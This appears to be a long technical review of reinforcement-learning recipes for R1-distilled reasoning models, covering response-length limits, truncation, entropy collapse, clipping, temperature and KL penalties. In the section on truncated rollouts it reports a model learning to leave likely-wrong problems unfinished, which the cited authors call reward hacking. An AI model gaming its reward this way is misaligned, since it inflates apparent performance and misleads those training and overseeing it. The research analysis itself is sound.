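Chen and colleagues spent around 80% of training time on generation, because generating a rollout takes a separate pass through the network for each token, whereas a finished rollout can be processed in a single pass. The distilled students average over 10,000 tokens on an AIME 2024 problem, according to He and colleagues. At that length, a batch of 128 problems with 16 rollouts each comes to about 20 million tokens, which on-policy training uses for a single update. The slowest rollouts cause the most delay, because the update usually waits for the last one to finish. If the model gets stuck repeating itself, the rollout runs until it reaches the response-length limit, so the limit determines how long the update has to wait.

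The lower response-length limit explains only part of DeepScaleR's 18-fold reduction in GPU hours compared with a copy of R1's schedule. Luo and colleagues assumed that the copy would take about 8,000 steps at 32K tokens or more, while DeepScaleR ran for roughly 1,700 steps. That works out to about 8.8 GPU hours per step for the copy and 2.2 for DeepScaleR. Using fewer GPU hours per step therefore accounts for a factor of about four, and taking fewer steps for a factor of nearly five.

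### DeepScaleR's three stages

Agentica's page for DeepScaleR gives inconsistent figures for accuracy on AIME 2024. It lists a rise from 33% to 43% in the second stage (16K), then from 38% to 43% in the third (24K). Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, the page for a later model, gives the sequence as 33%, 38% and 43%, so the first "43%" is almost certainly an error.

| Limit | Steps | Rollouts per problem | AIME 2024, corrected |
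|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 0 to 1,040 | 8 | 22.9 → 33 |
| 16K | 1,040 to 1,520 | 16 | 33 → 38 |
| 24K | from 1,520 | 16 | 38 → 43 |

The first stage starts from 22.9%, but the same student scores 28.8% when it has room to finish, so the 8K limit alone lowered its score by 5.9 points. More than half of the stage's 10-point rise could therefore come from the student learning to solve within 8K tokens what it could already solve with more. Measured from 28.8%, the stage added about 4 points. That figure may slightly understate the gain, since the trained model probably still lost some answers to the limit.

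The later stages have a similar problem. Raising the limit from 8K to 16K lets some responses finish that would otherwise have failed, so accuracy can rise before the model has learned anything new. Separating the two effects requires testing the same saved model under both limits. Agentica reports that DeepCoder-14B scores 45.6% on LiveCodeBench v5 at 16K and 57.9% at 32K. The student it started from scores 50.2% and 53.0%. Reinforcement learning therefore appears to have lowered the score by 4.6 points at 16K and raised it by 4.9 points at 32K.

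DeepScaleR also doubled the number of rollouts per problem when it first raised the limit. A larger group gives a better baseline, so the second and third stages might have gone somewhat better than the first even if the limit had stayed at 8K.

### How truncation enters the reward

He and colleagues worked out what a limit does to the quantity that training maximises. Call the limit T, the length of a response |y| and its reward r. Every response is either within the limit or over it, and those over it score 0. The expected reward on a problem is therefore

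$$\mathbb{E}[r] = P(|y| \le T)\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[r \,\big|\, |y| \le T\big] + P(|y| > T)\cdot 0$$

The second term vanishes, which leaves

$$\text{expected reward} = \text{share of responses that finish} \times \text{accuracy of those that finish}$$

The same identity holds for a whole batch if all the rollouts are pooled before counting. Training can raise the reward by improving either factor, and the objective does not favour better reasoning over shorter text.

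In a hypothetical example with 100 rollouts, 60 finish at first and 42 of those are correct, so the reward is 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42. After some training, 90 finish and 54 of those are correct, so the reward is 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54. The reward rises by more than a quarter even though the accuracy of finished answers falls from 70% to 60%.

This could mean that the model has become hasty, but the totals would also be 54 correct out of 90 if the original 60 responses stayed the same, with 42 correct, and 12 of the 30 newly finished ones were correct. The model tends to write long responses when it is struggling, so bringing them under the limit can lower average accuracy without making any previously correct answer wrong.

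Skywork's training followed this pattern. When He and colleagues began training Skywork-OR1-Math-7B with an 8K limit, about 40% of responses exceeded it. Over the first 100 steps, the share of truncated responses fell steeply and the reward rose, but the accuracy of finished responses dropped sharply. That accuracy began to improve only afterward, and slowly. Judged by reward alone, the model would have seemed to improve steadily at mathematics from the first step.

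The early drop did no lasting harm. At the end of the 8K stage, He and colleagues tested the model on AIME 2024 with a 32K limit and found that it was about as accurate as the original student. Its average response had shrunk from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. After training, more than half of the text the model had learned to write from R1 was unnecessary, at least on these problems. Shorter responses also reduce the cost of using the model, a benefit that an accuracy table doesn't show.

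### Length after the limit rises

Models trained to be brief gave longer responses again as soon as the limit was raised. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B's responses grew longer in its second and third stages, and its accuracy rose along with their length. Chen and colleagues saw the same with their 7B model. Within 500 steps of raising the limit from 8K to 16K, its average response on the training problems grew from 4,000 tokens to about 6,500, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%. Both then levelled off. Raising the limit to 24K and 32K brought similar but later rises.

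Evidence from *Scaling Up RL* is mixed on whether longer responses caused the better scores. The project trained the 1.5B student and deliberately kept the limit at 8K until the last run, whereas DeepScaleR had raised it. In the second run, validation scores kept improving while response length barely changed. In the third, length jumped only because the model had begun repeating itself. When the team raised the limit to 16K in the last run, the model adapted quickly, but gains on hard mathematics such as AIME were marginal, and other subjects benefited more.

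DeepScaleR started from the same student, used the same mathematics problems, and gained about 10 points after it first raised its limit. The two runs differ in almost everything else, including the four other kinds of task in *Scaling Up RL* and its far longer training at 8K. Still, *Scaling Up RL* suggests that a small model can achieve much of the improvement within 8K tokens if it trains for long enough, and that DeepScaleR may have raised its limit while there was more to gain at the shorter one.

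### Whether a short first stage improves the final model

Three experiments compare runs with and without an 8K stage.

| Experiment | Starting model | Limits compared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | R1's 7B student | 16K throughout; 8K then 16K | both about 60% on AIME 2024 |
| Chen and colleagues | R1's 7B student | 24K throughout; 16K then 24K; 8K then 16K then 24K | little gain; better; best |
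| AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 | NVIDIA's own distilled 7B model | 16K only; 8K then 16K | 51.8% and 56.7% on AIME 2025 |

He et al. raised the response-length limit from 8K to 16K tokens at step 540. Accuracy began to rise immediately, and within roughly 500 more steps it matched that of a run that used 16K from the start. The schedule saved about 100 hours of training over 1,000 steps. On this evidence, a short first stage saves training time without raising or lowering the accuracy eventually reached.

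Chen and colleagues got a different result. Their model got worse at first, as it learned to compress its reasoning, and took 1,000 to 2,000 steps to recover. DeepScaleR's curve has no such dip, probably because its starting score was already measured with truncated responses. The run that began at 16K was ahead during this period, but the first run quickly overtook it after moving to 16K and stayed ahead. The run that used 24K throughout took far longer and gained little.

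In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Zihan Liu, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) repeated the test on a model they had distilled from R1 themselves, as part of a wider study of starting models. Their 8K stage lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 48.4% to 44.6%. The 16K stage raised it to 56.7%, while a copy that skipped the 8K stage levelled off at 51.8%. With 64 responses per problem, the 4.9-point gap is well beyond sampling error, but each figure comes from a single run.

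Their explanation is that R1's responses are too long and intricate for a 7B model to reproduce reliably, and that the 8K limit forces the model to reason more compactly, in a way that scales better when the limit is raised. The timing fits this explanation reasonably well. Average length fell from over 5,000 tokens to around 4,000 in the first 600 steps, as accuracy dropped, and stayed near 4,000 as accuracy recovered.

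Waiting for the recovery should be unnecessary if compression is what matters. To test this as well, Liu and colleagues stopped the 8K stage at three different points and gave each version the same 16K stage.

| Steps at 8K | AIME 2025 after 8K | AIME 2025 after 16K | AIME 2024 after 16K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 44.6 | 56.7 | 65.3 |
| 1,600 | 46.5 | 56.7 | 66.3 |
| 2,300 | 46.8 | 54.8 | 66.1 |

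Nearly doubling the length of the first stage did not improve the results. Even the shortest version ran for twice as long as the responses took to shorten, so an 8K stage of 600 steps might work as well.

The copies in this comparison differed in more than the response-length limit. Liu and colleagues used relatively easy problems in the 8K stage, mostly ones that R1 answers in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. The copy that skipped the stage missed these problems and at least 1,200 steps of training. The extra steps are unlikely to explain the gap, since that copy had stopped improving, but starting with easy problems might have helped at any limit. Chen and colleagues' experiment avoids this weakness because all three of their runs used the same full set of problems.

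He and colleagues found the same final accuracy either way, but Chen and colleagues didn't. Both used R1's 7B student, so the starting model can't explain the disagreement, though measurement might explain some of it. He and colleagues tracked accuracy with only 8 responses per problem, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 points for any one evaluation, so there could be a modest difference between two curves that both settle at "about 60%". Chen and colleagues plotted accuracy against GPU hours, which puts long limits at a disadvantage because they allow fewer updates per hour.

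Another possible explanation is the choice of problems. Chen and colleagues used their full set here, whereas He and colleagues had filtered out the problems their student always solved. Such easy problems normally give GRPO nothing to learn from, but at 8K some rollouts will overrun and fail. The group then has mixed results, which GRPO can learn from, even if the main lesson is to be brief. At 24K, most of these problems would have taught the model nothing. This could explain why starting at 24K gave a weak result while Skywork found no such penalty at 16K, but nobody has tested it.

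### Starting models that may suit a short limit badly

*Light-R1* (Wen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports difficulty reproducing DeepScaleR's success when applying the same recipe to the 14B model distilled from R1. Chen and colleagues describe this as a loss of performance from training with an 8K response limit, but *Light-R1* doesn't single out the limit.

Wen and colleagues' next steps suggest that they wanted to avoid early shortening. They trained with a 24K limit as a compromise between the resources needed for rollouts, the share of responses cut off and accuracy at 32K. They also added a length reward, which gives slightly more for short correct answers, and capped the bonus so that response length would not collapse at the start. Length and reward both rose from the beginning, without a dip.

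*Light-R1*'s gains were small. After about 220 steps, accuracy had risen from 72.3% to 74.0% on AIME 2024 and from 58.9% to 60.2% on AIME 2025. The run took 42 hours on 128 A100 chips, or nearly 5,400 GPU hours, more than all of DeepScaleR's training. Chen and colleagues later started the same 14B student with an 8K limit and finished at 78.6% and 67.4%. The comparison isn't fair to *Light-R1*, because its model had already had extra fine-tuning on 3,000 hard problems and its run was short. But it does show that an 8K limit is no obstacle at 14B and that a smooth training curve doesn't guarantee a large gain.

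A stronger warning comes from HKUNLP, a language-processing group at the University of Hong Kong, which tried DeepScaleR's recipe on Qwen3, a newer family of reasoning models from Alibaba, rather than on an R1 student. It saw marginal gains or even declines. The group considers shortening responses in the first stage risky and recommends letting the model think for longer from the start. An, Xie and colleagues used limits of 40K, 48K and 52K over 700 steps in the resulting project, POLARIS, so even the first stage allowed longer responses than most of the runs above did at any stage.

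These results could be consistent with each other. R1's 7B student could shorten its responses by more than half without lowering its AIME score, so an 8K limit removed mostly padding for that model. A limit could hurt a model more if it uses its long responses well. If so, it makes sense to test how far the starting model's accuracy falls with fewer tokens, and whether a short period of training restores it, before choosing a limit. However, POLARIS changed the difficulty and variety of its problems as well as the limits, so its success doesn't isolate the effect of length.

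*SIRI* (2025) repeats the compression in cycles. The response-length limit follows a cosine curve, falling to force the model to cut needless text and then rising to let it explore. The 8K-to-16K schedule can be seen as a single such cycle. *SIRI* also finds that other methods for shortening responses score well below DeepScaleR on accuracy.

### Penalising or excluding truncated responses

Scoring an unfinished response 0 treats it as wrong, even if it was a few hundred tokens from the right answer. One remedy is to leave truncated rollouts out of the update, which is called masking or overlong filtering. DAPO, a 2025 training method for base models, made this practice popular. In its experiments, the penalty for truncation was unfair to sound reasoning and made training less stable at a 16K limit.

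For truncated responses, He and colleagues tested two methods, which differ in whether these responses still count towards the group's mean and standard deviation when advantages are calculated. In a group of 8 rollouts with 3 correct answers, 2 wrong answers and 3 truncated responses, the mean and standard deviation would come from either all 8 rollouts or only the 5 complete ones.

| Treatment of truncated rollouts | Correct | Wrong | Truncated |
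|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0 like any failure | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Count in the baseline, then leave out | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Leave out of the baseline too | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0 |

The last rule penalizes wrong answers more than before and does not penalize running out of space, so the model does best by never finishing a problem it is likely to get wrong. When He and colleagues trained the 7B student this way at 8K, finished responses became more accurate, as intended, but the share of truncated ones climbed steadily and overall training accuracy fell. They regard this as a form of reward hacking. The rise in truncation also shrinks the effective batch, because more and more rollouts contribute nothing.

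The middle rule works better because its advantages no longer sum to zero. The finished rollouts in the example get a net push of about +2.3, so training still favours finishing. In the experiment, its results fell between those of the other two rules.

At the end of the 8K stage, all three versions had the same accuracy on AIME 2024 when tested with a 32K limit. The version that penalised truncation produced shorter responses, so He and colleagues kept the penalty. They tried the alternatives only in this first stage.

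Liu and colleagues compared excluding truncated responses with penalising them at every stage of mathematics training. Excluding them clearly helped at an 8K limit, which about 30% of responses initially exceeded. The benefit was smaller at 16K and close to zero at 24K. At 32K, penalising them worked better. The team also tested both versions of the final model with a 64K limit.

| Final stage, 32K | Test limit | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
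|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated excluded | 32K | 70.2 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Truncated penalised | 32K | 71.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| Truncated excluded | 64K | 72.4 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| Truncated penalised | 64K | 73.0 | 64.8 | 54.5 | 48.7 |

A mismatch between the training and test limits would explain the reversal. A model trained at 8K and tested at 32K has room in the test to finish most of the responses that training cut off, so the penalty discourages responses that would have been fine in the test. When both limits are 32K, an overlong response fails in both training and the test, so the penalty is accurate. The 64K results on AIME are consistent with this, since the advantage from penalising shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.6 and 0.3 once responses have more room. On code the advantage hardly shrinks, so some other factor must be involved.

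I would not lean heavily on the 32K result, though.

The AIME gaps of 1.2 points are about the size of the standard error on such a difference, and each version had only one run. Every stage after the first also started from the version that had excluded truncated responses, because that version had done best. When Liu and colleagues tried the penalty at 32K, the model had therefore already gone through three stages with no penalty for exceeding the length limit. The gain may have come from penalising such a model for the first time, in which case a model penalised from the start would gain less at 32K.

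Agentica reaches a different conclusion from its work on DeepCoder-14B, where it excluded truncated responses throughout training. The model's accuracy rose from 57.9% at 32K to 60.6% at 64K, while the distilled student stayed at 53.0%. Agentica credits the exclusion for the model's ability to use the longer limit. The NVIDIA results make that doubtful, because both versions of NVIDIA's model improved at 64K, and the one trained with the penalty in its last stage remained ahead on all four benchmarks.

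The remaining disagreement is about 8K, where Liu and colleagues found a benefit from exclusion and He and colleagues found none. Here the starting models differ, since Liu and colleagues used their own distilled model. But truncation rates don't explain the disagreement, because He and colleagues' model exceeded the limit more often at the start, about 40% of the time against 30%, and so should have gained more from exclusion. Other differences are at least as likely to matter. He and colleagues made two updates per batch and added a term to keep entropy up, while Liu and colleagues trained strictly on-policy.

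The problems also differed in difficulty. Liu and colleagues used easy problems at 8K, where a truncated attempt is more likely to have reached the right answer if allowed to continue, so a score of 0 is more often wrong. On Skywork's harder problems, many of the truncated attempts would have failed anyway. Continuing a sample of the truncated rollouts to 32K and counting how many are correct would test this with little compute.

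## Experiments on entropy collapse

Reinforcement learning can also stall because the model becomes too certain of what to write. Its rollouts for a problem are then nearly alike, which leaves GRPO with little to compare. Researchers track this by measuring entropy, and both Skywork and NVIDIA saw it fall close to zero early in some of their runs on models distilled from R1. Their experiments show fairly clearly what causes the fall and how to prevent it. It is harder to establish whether low entropy itself makes a model less accurate, and studies of other models have found runs where it did little or no harm.

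### What entropy measures and why GRPO needs it

Before writing each token, the model gives a probability p_v to every token v in its vocabulary. The entropy at that position is

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$$

and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three tokens give about 1.03 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.11. To get one figure for a model, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, average H over the tokens in each response and then over responses. The result is usually well below 1 nat, because the preceding text leaves little doubt about most tokens in a worked solution.

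GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every rollout receives the same reward. If the model solves a problem with probability p, all 16 rollouts in a group receive the same reward with probability p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶, which is almost zero at p = 0.5 and 72% at p = 0.98. As entropy falls, the model's solutions to a given problem become more alike, so its success rate on more problems moves towards 0 or 1.

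Entropy collapse also reduces how much the model learns from groups with mixed results. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, derive the size of the update for a single token. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token and converts the logits into probabilities. On-policy GRPO moves the logit of a sampled token in proportion to A(1 − p), where A is the advantage and p is the token's probability. This is 0.5A for a token with probability 0.5, but only 0.02A for one with probability 0.98. A model that gives a bad step a probability near 1 therefore hardly changes until it samples an alternative.

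The same analysis explains why entropy tends to fall. A positive advantage raises the probability of the sampled token at the expense of all the others. Since the model samples likely tokens most often, positive advantages mostly make likely tokens likelier. Negative advantages mostly take probability from likely tokens and spread it over the rest. Jin and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model from which DeepSeek made its 7B student. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they trained the model without the tokens that had negative advantages, and at 0.88 when they instead left out the tokens that had positive advantages.

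Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, test a more general formula from earlier work, which predicts how a small update changes the entropy at one position:

$$\Delta H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log p_v,\ \Delta z_v\big)$$

Here Δz_v is the change in the logit of token v, and the covariance weights each token by its probability. Entropy falls if the update favours tokens that were already likely. In models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, the formula correctly predicted whether entropy rose or fell between consecutive checkpoints 95.5% of the time, excluding failed runs.

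### More than one update per batch

He and colleagues started their entropy experiments from the 7B model distilled from R1 and used no entropy bonus or KL penalty. Their baseline generated 16 rollouts for each of 64 problems and made one update. They then increased the number of updates, either by splitting the batch into smaller parts or by going through the whole batch more than once.

| Problems per batch of rollouts | Problems per update | Passes through the batch | Updates per batch | Entropy |
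|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 1 | 1 | gradual decline |
| 64 | 32 | 1 | 2 | early collapse |
| 64 | 64 | 2 | 2 | early collapse |
| 64 | 16 | 1 | 4 | early collapse |
| 64 | 64 | 4 | 4 | early collapse |
| 32 | 32 | 1 | 1 | no collapse |
| 16 | 16 | 1 | 1 | no collapse |
| 256 | 64 | 1 | 4 | early collapse |

Entropy collapsed within a few training steps in all four off-policy variants of the baseline, and their test accuracy then stopped improving consistently. The on-policy baseline improved more slowly at first but reached a higher final accuracy.

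Splitting a batch makes later updates off-policy, and it also makes each update noisier because it uses fewer problems. The other rows in the table separate these effects. Entropy still collapsed when runs went through the full batch repeatedly, with 64 problems in every update. It did not collapse in on-policy runs with only 32 or 16 problems per update, even though those runs had all the extra noise. Given enough steps, they also outperformed the off-policy runs with the same number of problems per update. The stale rollouts are therefore the likely cause of the collapse.

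The total number of updates does not seem to explain the collapse. A run with four updates per batch makes four times as many updates by any given step as a run with one, but the baseline made 2,700 updates over 2,700 steps with only a gradual decline in entropy. Chen and colleagues saw entropy collapse at around 100 steps with two or four updates per batch, which is at most about 400 updates. Collapse never occurred in their runs with a single update per batch.

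Extra updates per batch barely change the training time. In Skywork's runs, 1,000 steps took 116 hours with one update per batch, 114 with two and 118 with four. Anyone who has enough compute to generate the rollouts can therefore avoid this kind of collapse by using each batch for only one update, and will waste little computing time. Some training systems don't allow this, however. In asynchronous training, for instance, the model keeps updating while other machines are still generating rollouts, so some of the data is always slightly old.

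Skywork found little sign that more varied rollouts keep entropy up. On-policy runs with 16, 32 or 64 problems per batch had similar entropy, as did runs with 4, 8 or 16 rollouts per problem. Increasing the batch from 64 to 256 problems while keeping four updates did not prevent collapse, and may have brought it on sooner. Larger batches and groups did improve test accuracy considerably for a similar number of training hours, on proportionally more GPUs, even where entropy stayed much the same.

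### Raising the upper clipping bound

Stale rollouts affect entropy partly through clipping. With the clipping parameter ε at 0.2, a token with probability 0.80 in a correct rollout can rise to 0.96, but one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. The upper bound therefore restricts increases for unlikely tokens that led to a correct answer, while a token that starts above 0.83 can rise to 1 without reaching its bound.

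Park and colleagues mathematically split the change in entropy into a part due to the rewards and a part due to each clipping bound. To isolate the effect of clipping, they considered random rewards, for which the reward part averages to zero. The upper bound lowers entropy and the lower bound raises it, provided most of the probability sits on a few tokens, as it does in pretrained language models. Entropy can therefore drift downwards even when the rewards carry no information. Strictly on-policy training avoids this drift because the clip never takes effect.

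Extra updates per batch can speed up changes in entropy in either direction. Jin and colleagues found that with both clipping bounds at 0.2, more updates made entropy fall faster. With the upper bound at 0.28, entropy rose during training, and more updates made it rise faster.

DAPO introduced clip-higher, a remedy that raises only the upper clipping bound. He et al. tested it on their run with four updates per batch, keeping the lower bound at 0.2. Upper bounds of 0.25 and 0.265 prevented early collapse and improved test accuracy. At 0.28, DAPO's recommended value, entropy rose sharply and accuracy did not improve.

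NVIDIA's results suggest that the best upper clipping bound depends on the rest of the setup. In *Scaling Up RL*, the long run on the 1.5B student, a bound of 0.4 gave the best validation scores even with four updates per batch. Entropy collapsed in Chen and colleagues' off-policy run on the 7B student even though it used clip-higher. Because a bound that is too high for one run can be harmless in another, clip-higher is a less dependable fix than on-policy training.

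### Entropy bonuses

A more direct approach is to reward entropy by adding αH to the training objective, where H is the entropy and α sets the size of the reward. In He and colleagues' preliminary runs, α = 0.005 prevented collapse better than 0.001 and gave higher test accuracy.

They later tried five values of the coefficient α on a version of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B saved after its first training stage. With α at 0.0001, entropy kept falling towards zero. With 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, it eventually shot up and the model broke down, sooner for the larger values. These four values included the one that had worked best in the preliminary runs. Even with α fixed at 0.001 and every other setting the same, entropy fell steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rose steadily on another.

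He and colleagues responded with a bonus that adjusts itself. It works as follows.

1. Set a running coefficient c to 0, the target entropy to 0.2 and the step size to 0.005.
2. At each training step, estimate the current entropy e from the rollouts.
3. If e is at or below 0.2, use α = c in this step's objective. Otherwise use α = 0.
4. If e is below 0.2, add 0.005 to c for the next step. If e is above 0.2, subtract 0.005.
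5. Return to step 2.

If entropy stays below the target for three steps in a row at the start of training, α takes the values 0, 0.005 and 0.010. The last of these would break the model if it stayed on permanently. Here it does less damage because the bonus switches off as soon as entropy passes 0.2. (He and colleagues require α never to be negative, so c presumably stops at 0 on the way down. Otherwise a long period of high entropy would leave c negative, and the bonus would at first push entropy down.)

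They also exclude groups with identical rewards from the batch, because such groups would still count towards the bonus and increase its relative weight.

He and colleagues again tested this method on the run with four updates per batch. The adaptive bonus prevented collapse and raised test accuracy, but entropy remained unstable. They suspect that the bonus raises the probability of many unsuitable tokens because it covers the whole vocabulary. They recommend it only for one or two updates per batch, where entropy was stable enough. The entropy of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, trained with two updates per batch, generally stayed at or above 0.2 while the model's AIME 2024 accuracy rose steadily.

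Jin and colleagues propose reducing the weight of tokens with positive advantages when entropy drops below 0.2, because those tokens drive entropy down. When entropy is above 0.2, the method restores their weight. This kept entropy near the target in their base-model experiments, but nobody has reported trying it on models distilled from R1.

### Sampling temperature

Temperature changes entropy before any learning. The sampler divides the logits by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a temperature of 0.6 turns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into about 0.61, 0.26 and 0.13. Evaluators often use 0.6 because it tends to improve accuracy, but in training it makes the rollouts in a group more alike.

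He and colleagues compared training temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 on an early version of their 32B model. At 0.6, learning was slow from the start and eventually stalled. The run at 1.0 had lower test accuracy in its first steps but improved more overall. Both runs used the adaptive bonus, which held entropy around 0.2, but it did not make up for the less varied rollouts at 0.6.

*Scaling Up RL* reports a similar pattern for the 1.5B student. Early in training, a temperature of 0.6 lowered both reward and AIME 2024 accuracy. At 1.2, rewards began lower but overtook those at 0.6. The higher temperature also worked better late in training, after the model had become much stronger. However, it only delayed entropy collapse.

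Liu and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They ran the 16K mathematics stage of AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 at three temperatures and tested every model at 0.6. The entropy figures below account for the training temperature.

| Training temperature | Entropy during training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | starts near 0.15, stays below 0.2 | 64.6 | 52.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 |
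| 0.85 | rises from 0.26 to 0.38 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 52.1 | 47.1 |
| 1.0 | falls from 0.4 to 0.22 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 45.7 |

From these and other trials, Liu and colleagues suggest choosing a temperature that keeps entropy around 0.3. They attribute the fall at 1.0 to the model answering less accurately when it samples so freely. Early rewards were 3 to 4 points lower than at 0.85, which they think drove the model back towards safe choices.

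The table gives stronger evidence for avoiding a training temperature of 0.6 than for the entropy figure of 0.3. Training at 0.85 beat 0.6 by 3.0 points on AIME 2024 and 4.4 on AIME 2025, with a standard error of about 1 point on each difference. The 0.85 and 1.0 runs scored almost the same on AIME 2025, and their 2.3-point gap on AIME 2024 comes from a single run at each temperature. The midpoint of the entropy range is also close to 0.3 in both runs. If entropy matters here, whether it rises or falls may matter as much as its level.

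A model can still improve when trained at a low temperature. Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for the first stage of code training and then raised it gradually to 1.0, with one update per batch throughout. Their 7B model improved at programming, but it had already trained on mathematics, and they did not test a higher starting temperature.

### The disagreement over the KL penalty

The KL penalty might also keep the model from becoming too certain by holding it near a reference model. Skywork dropped the penalty after an experiment on the 7B student. The team first trained the student with the penalty's weight, β, at 0.001, using the original student as the reference. They then continued training two copies, one with the same β and one with β at 0. The copy that kept the penalty moved rapidly back towards the original student, and its AIME 2024 accuracy improved little.

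*Scaling Up RL* favours a small penalty for moving away from the reference model. Other groups had removed the penalty, arguing that a model must move away from its starting point as it learns to reason. The paper argues that this applies mainly to base models. Models distilled from R1 can already write long, coherent solutions, so keeping them near the reference should do more good and less harm.

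That argument can't explain the disagreement, because Skywork also started from one of R1's students. The two setups differ in several other ways.

| Setting | Skywork's KL experiment | NVIDIA's long 1.5B run |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | R1's 7B student | R1's 1.5B student |
| β | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Reference model | original student throughout | replaced periodically by a recent version |
| Updates per batch | 2 | 4 |
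| Other protection against collapse | adaptive bonus | clip-higher, temperature of 1.2 |

The tenfold difference in β and the changing reference seem the most important. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the trained model now gives it 0.60. The penalty D for that token is 0.5 − log 0.5 − 1, or about 0.19. If the researchers then make the trained model the new reference, D drops to 0. The model keeps what it has learned without further penalty, and D restrains only later changes. With a fixed reference, D continues to penalize every lasting improvement.

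The NVIDIA team ran into the problem that Skywork describes. As training went on, the KL term took up a growing share of the objective and the updates became smaller, so the team introduced resets. Each reset replaced the reference model and cleared the optimizer state, the running averages of past gradients used to set the size of each update. When the team simply extended the first run, its Codeforces validation score dropped sharply, and training recovered after a reset. Because both changes happened together, this does not show which one caused the recovery.

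The same team compared plain GRPO with three ways to prevent entropy collapse: a penalty of β = 0.0001, clip-higher and an adaptive bonus. All three kept entropy higher than plain GRPO did. The team combined clip-higher with the penalty because the adaptive bonus needed more careful tuning. However, a penalty whose reference keeps changing can only slow the loss of entropy, since each new reference has the same entropy as the model it copies.

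Most groups have agreed with Skywork. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) omits the penalty, citing other work that found it negligible or counterproductive for reasoning. Even within NVIDIA, both AceReason projects removed it and avoided collapse through on-policy training. The evidence against a fixed reference with β at 0.001 is reasonably good. A small penalty with resets clearly allows long training, but nobody has compared it with the same long run at β = 0, so the penalty may not be necessary.

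### Whether low entropy itself reduces accuracy

He et al. conclude that faster entropy collapse generally goes with worse test accuracy, and that preventing the collapse is critical. Most of the experiments supporting this conclusion change something besides entropy.

| Intervention | What else it changes | Effect on accuracy in distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| More updates per batch | age of the rollouts, amount of clipping | lower at 7B |
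| Higher upper clipping bound | how far unlikely tokens can rise | higher at 0.25 and 0.265, no gain at 0.28 (7B) |
| Tighter lower clipping bound | how far tokens in wrong answers can fall | no gain, although entropy rose (1.5B) |
| Higher sampling temperature | the rollouts themselves and their rewards | higher than at 0.6 (1.5B, 7B, 32B) |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | probability of unsuitable tokens | higher at 7B with four updates |

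Skywork's test of the adaptive entropy bonus is the best evidence that entropy collapse harms models distilled from R1, because only the bonus targets entropy directly and the two runs used the same updates per batch, clipping and temperature. Accuracy was higher with the bonus, which kept entropy from falling almost to zero. The test doesn't show that more entropy is better in general, and each version was run only once.

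In *Scaling Up RL*, tightening the lower clipping bound from 0.2 to 0.1 raised entropy in the 1.5B student, as Park and colleagues' theory predicts, but the model learned less well. The tighter bound limited how much training could discourage tokens that led to wrong answers, so the extra entropy may have consisted largely of mistakes the model would otherwise have dropped.

Jin and colleagues made the broadest comparison, though they started from a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it with many variants of GRPO and measured average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 responses per problem.

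| Training method | Final entropy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with negative advantages left out | 0.015 | 42.3 |
| Entropy term inside the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 |
| Reweighting of positive advantages, target 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4 |
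| Upper clipping bound of 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 |
| Tokens with positive advantages left out | 0.884 | 42.7 |

Entropy varies by a factor of 60 in this table, while accuracy varies by less than 4 points and follows no clear trend. The two best models have entropies of 0.187 and 0.017. Making four updates per batch instead of one reduced entropy to less than a sixth of its value, yet accuracy rose slightly. This appears to contradict Skywork's result with the same number of updates.

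The averages hide differences between benchmarks. Compared with plain GRPO at four updates per batch, the adaptive bonus with a target of 0.37 scored 2.6 points higher on AIME 2024 and 3.8 higher on AIME 2025, but 6.9 lower on the easier AMC 2023. On AIME 2024, the collapsed run improved quickly and then levelled off, and the run with the bonus eventually passed it. These curves resemble Skywork's. Entropy may matter more on hard problems, where a model benefits from trying several approaches before settling on one.

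The starting model could also explain part of the conflict. Qwen2.5-Math-7B began at 20.4% on the five benchmarks, and every method at least doubled that score. Much of the improvement may have come from learning to use skills the model already had, which it can do before its entropy collapses. The models distilled from R1 have already learned to write long solutions, and their gains came slowly over hundreds or thousands of steps, so an early collapse would limit their improvement more.

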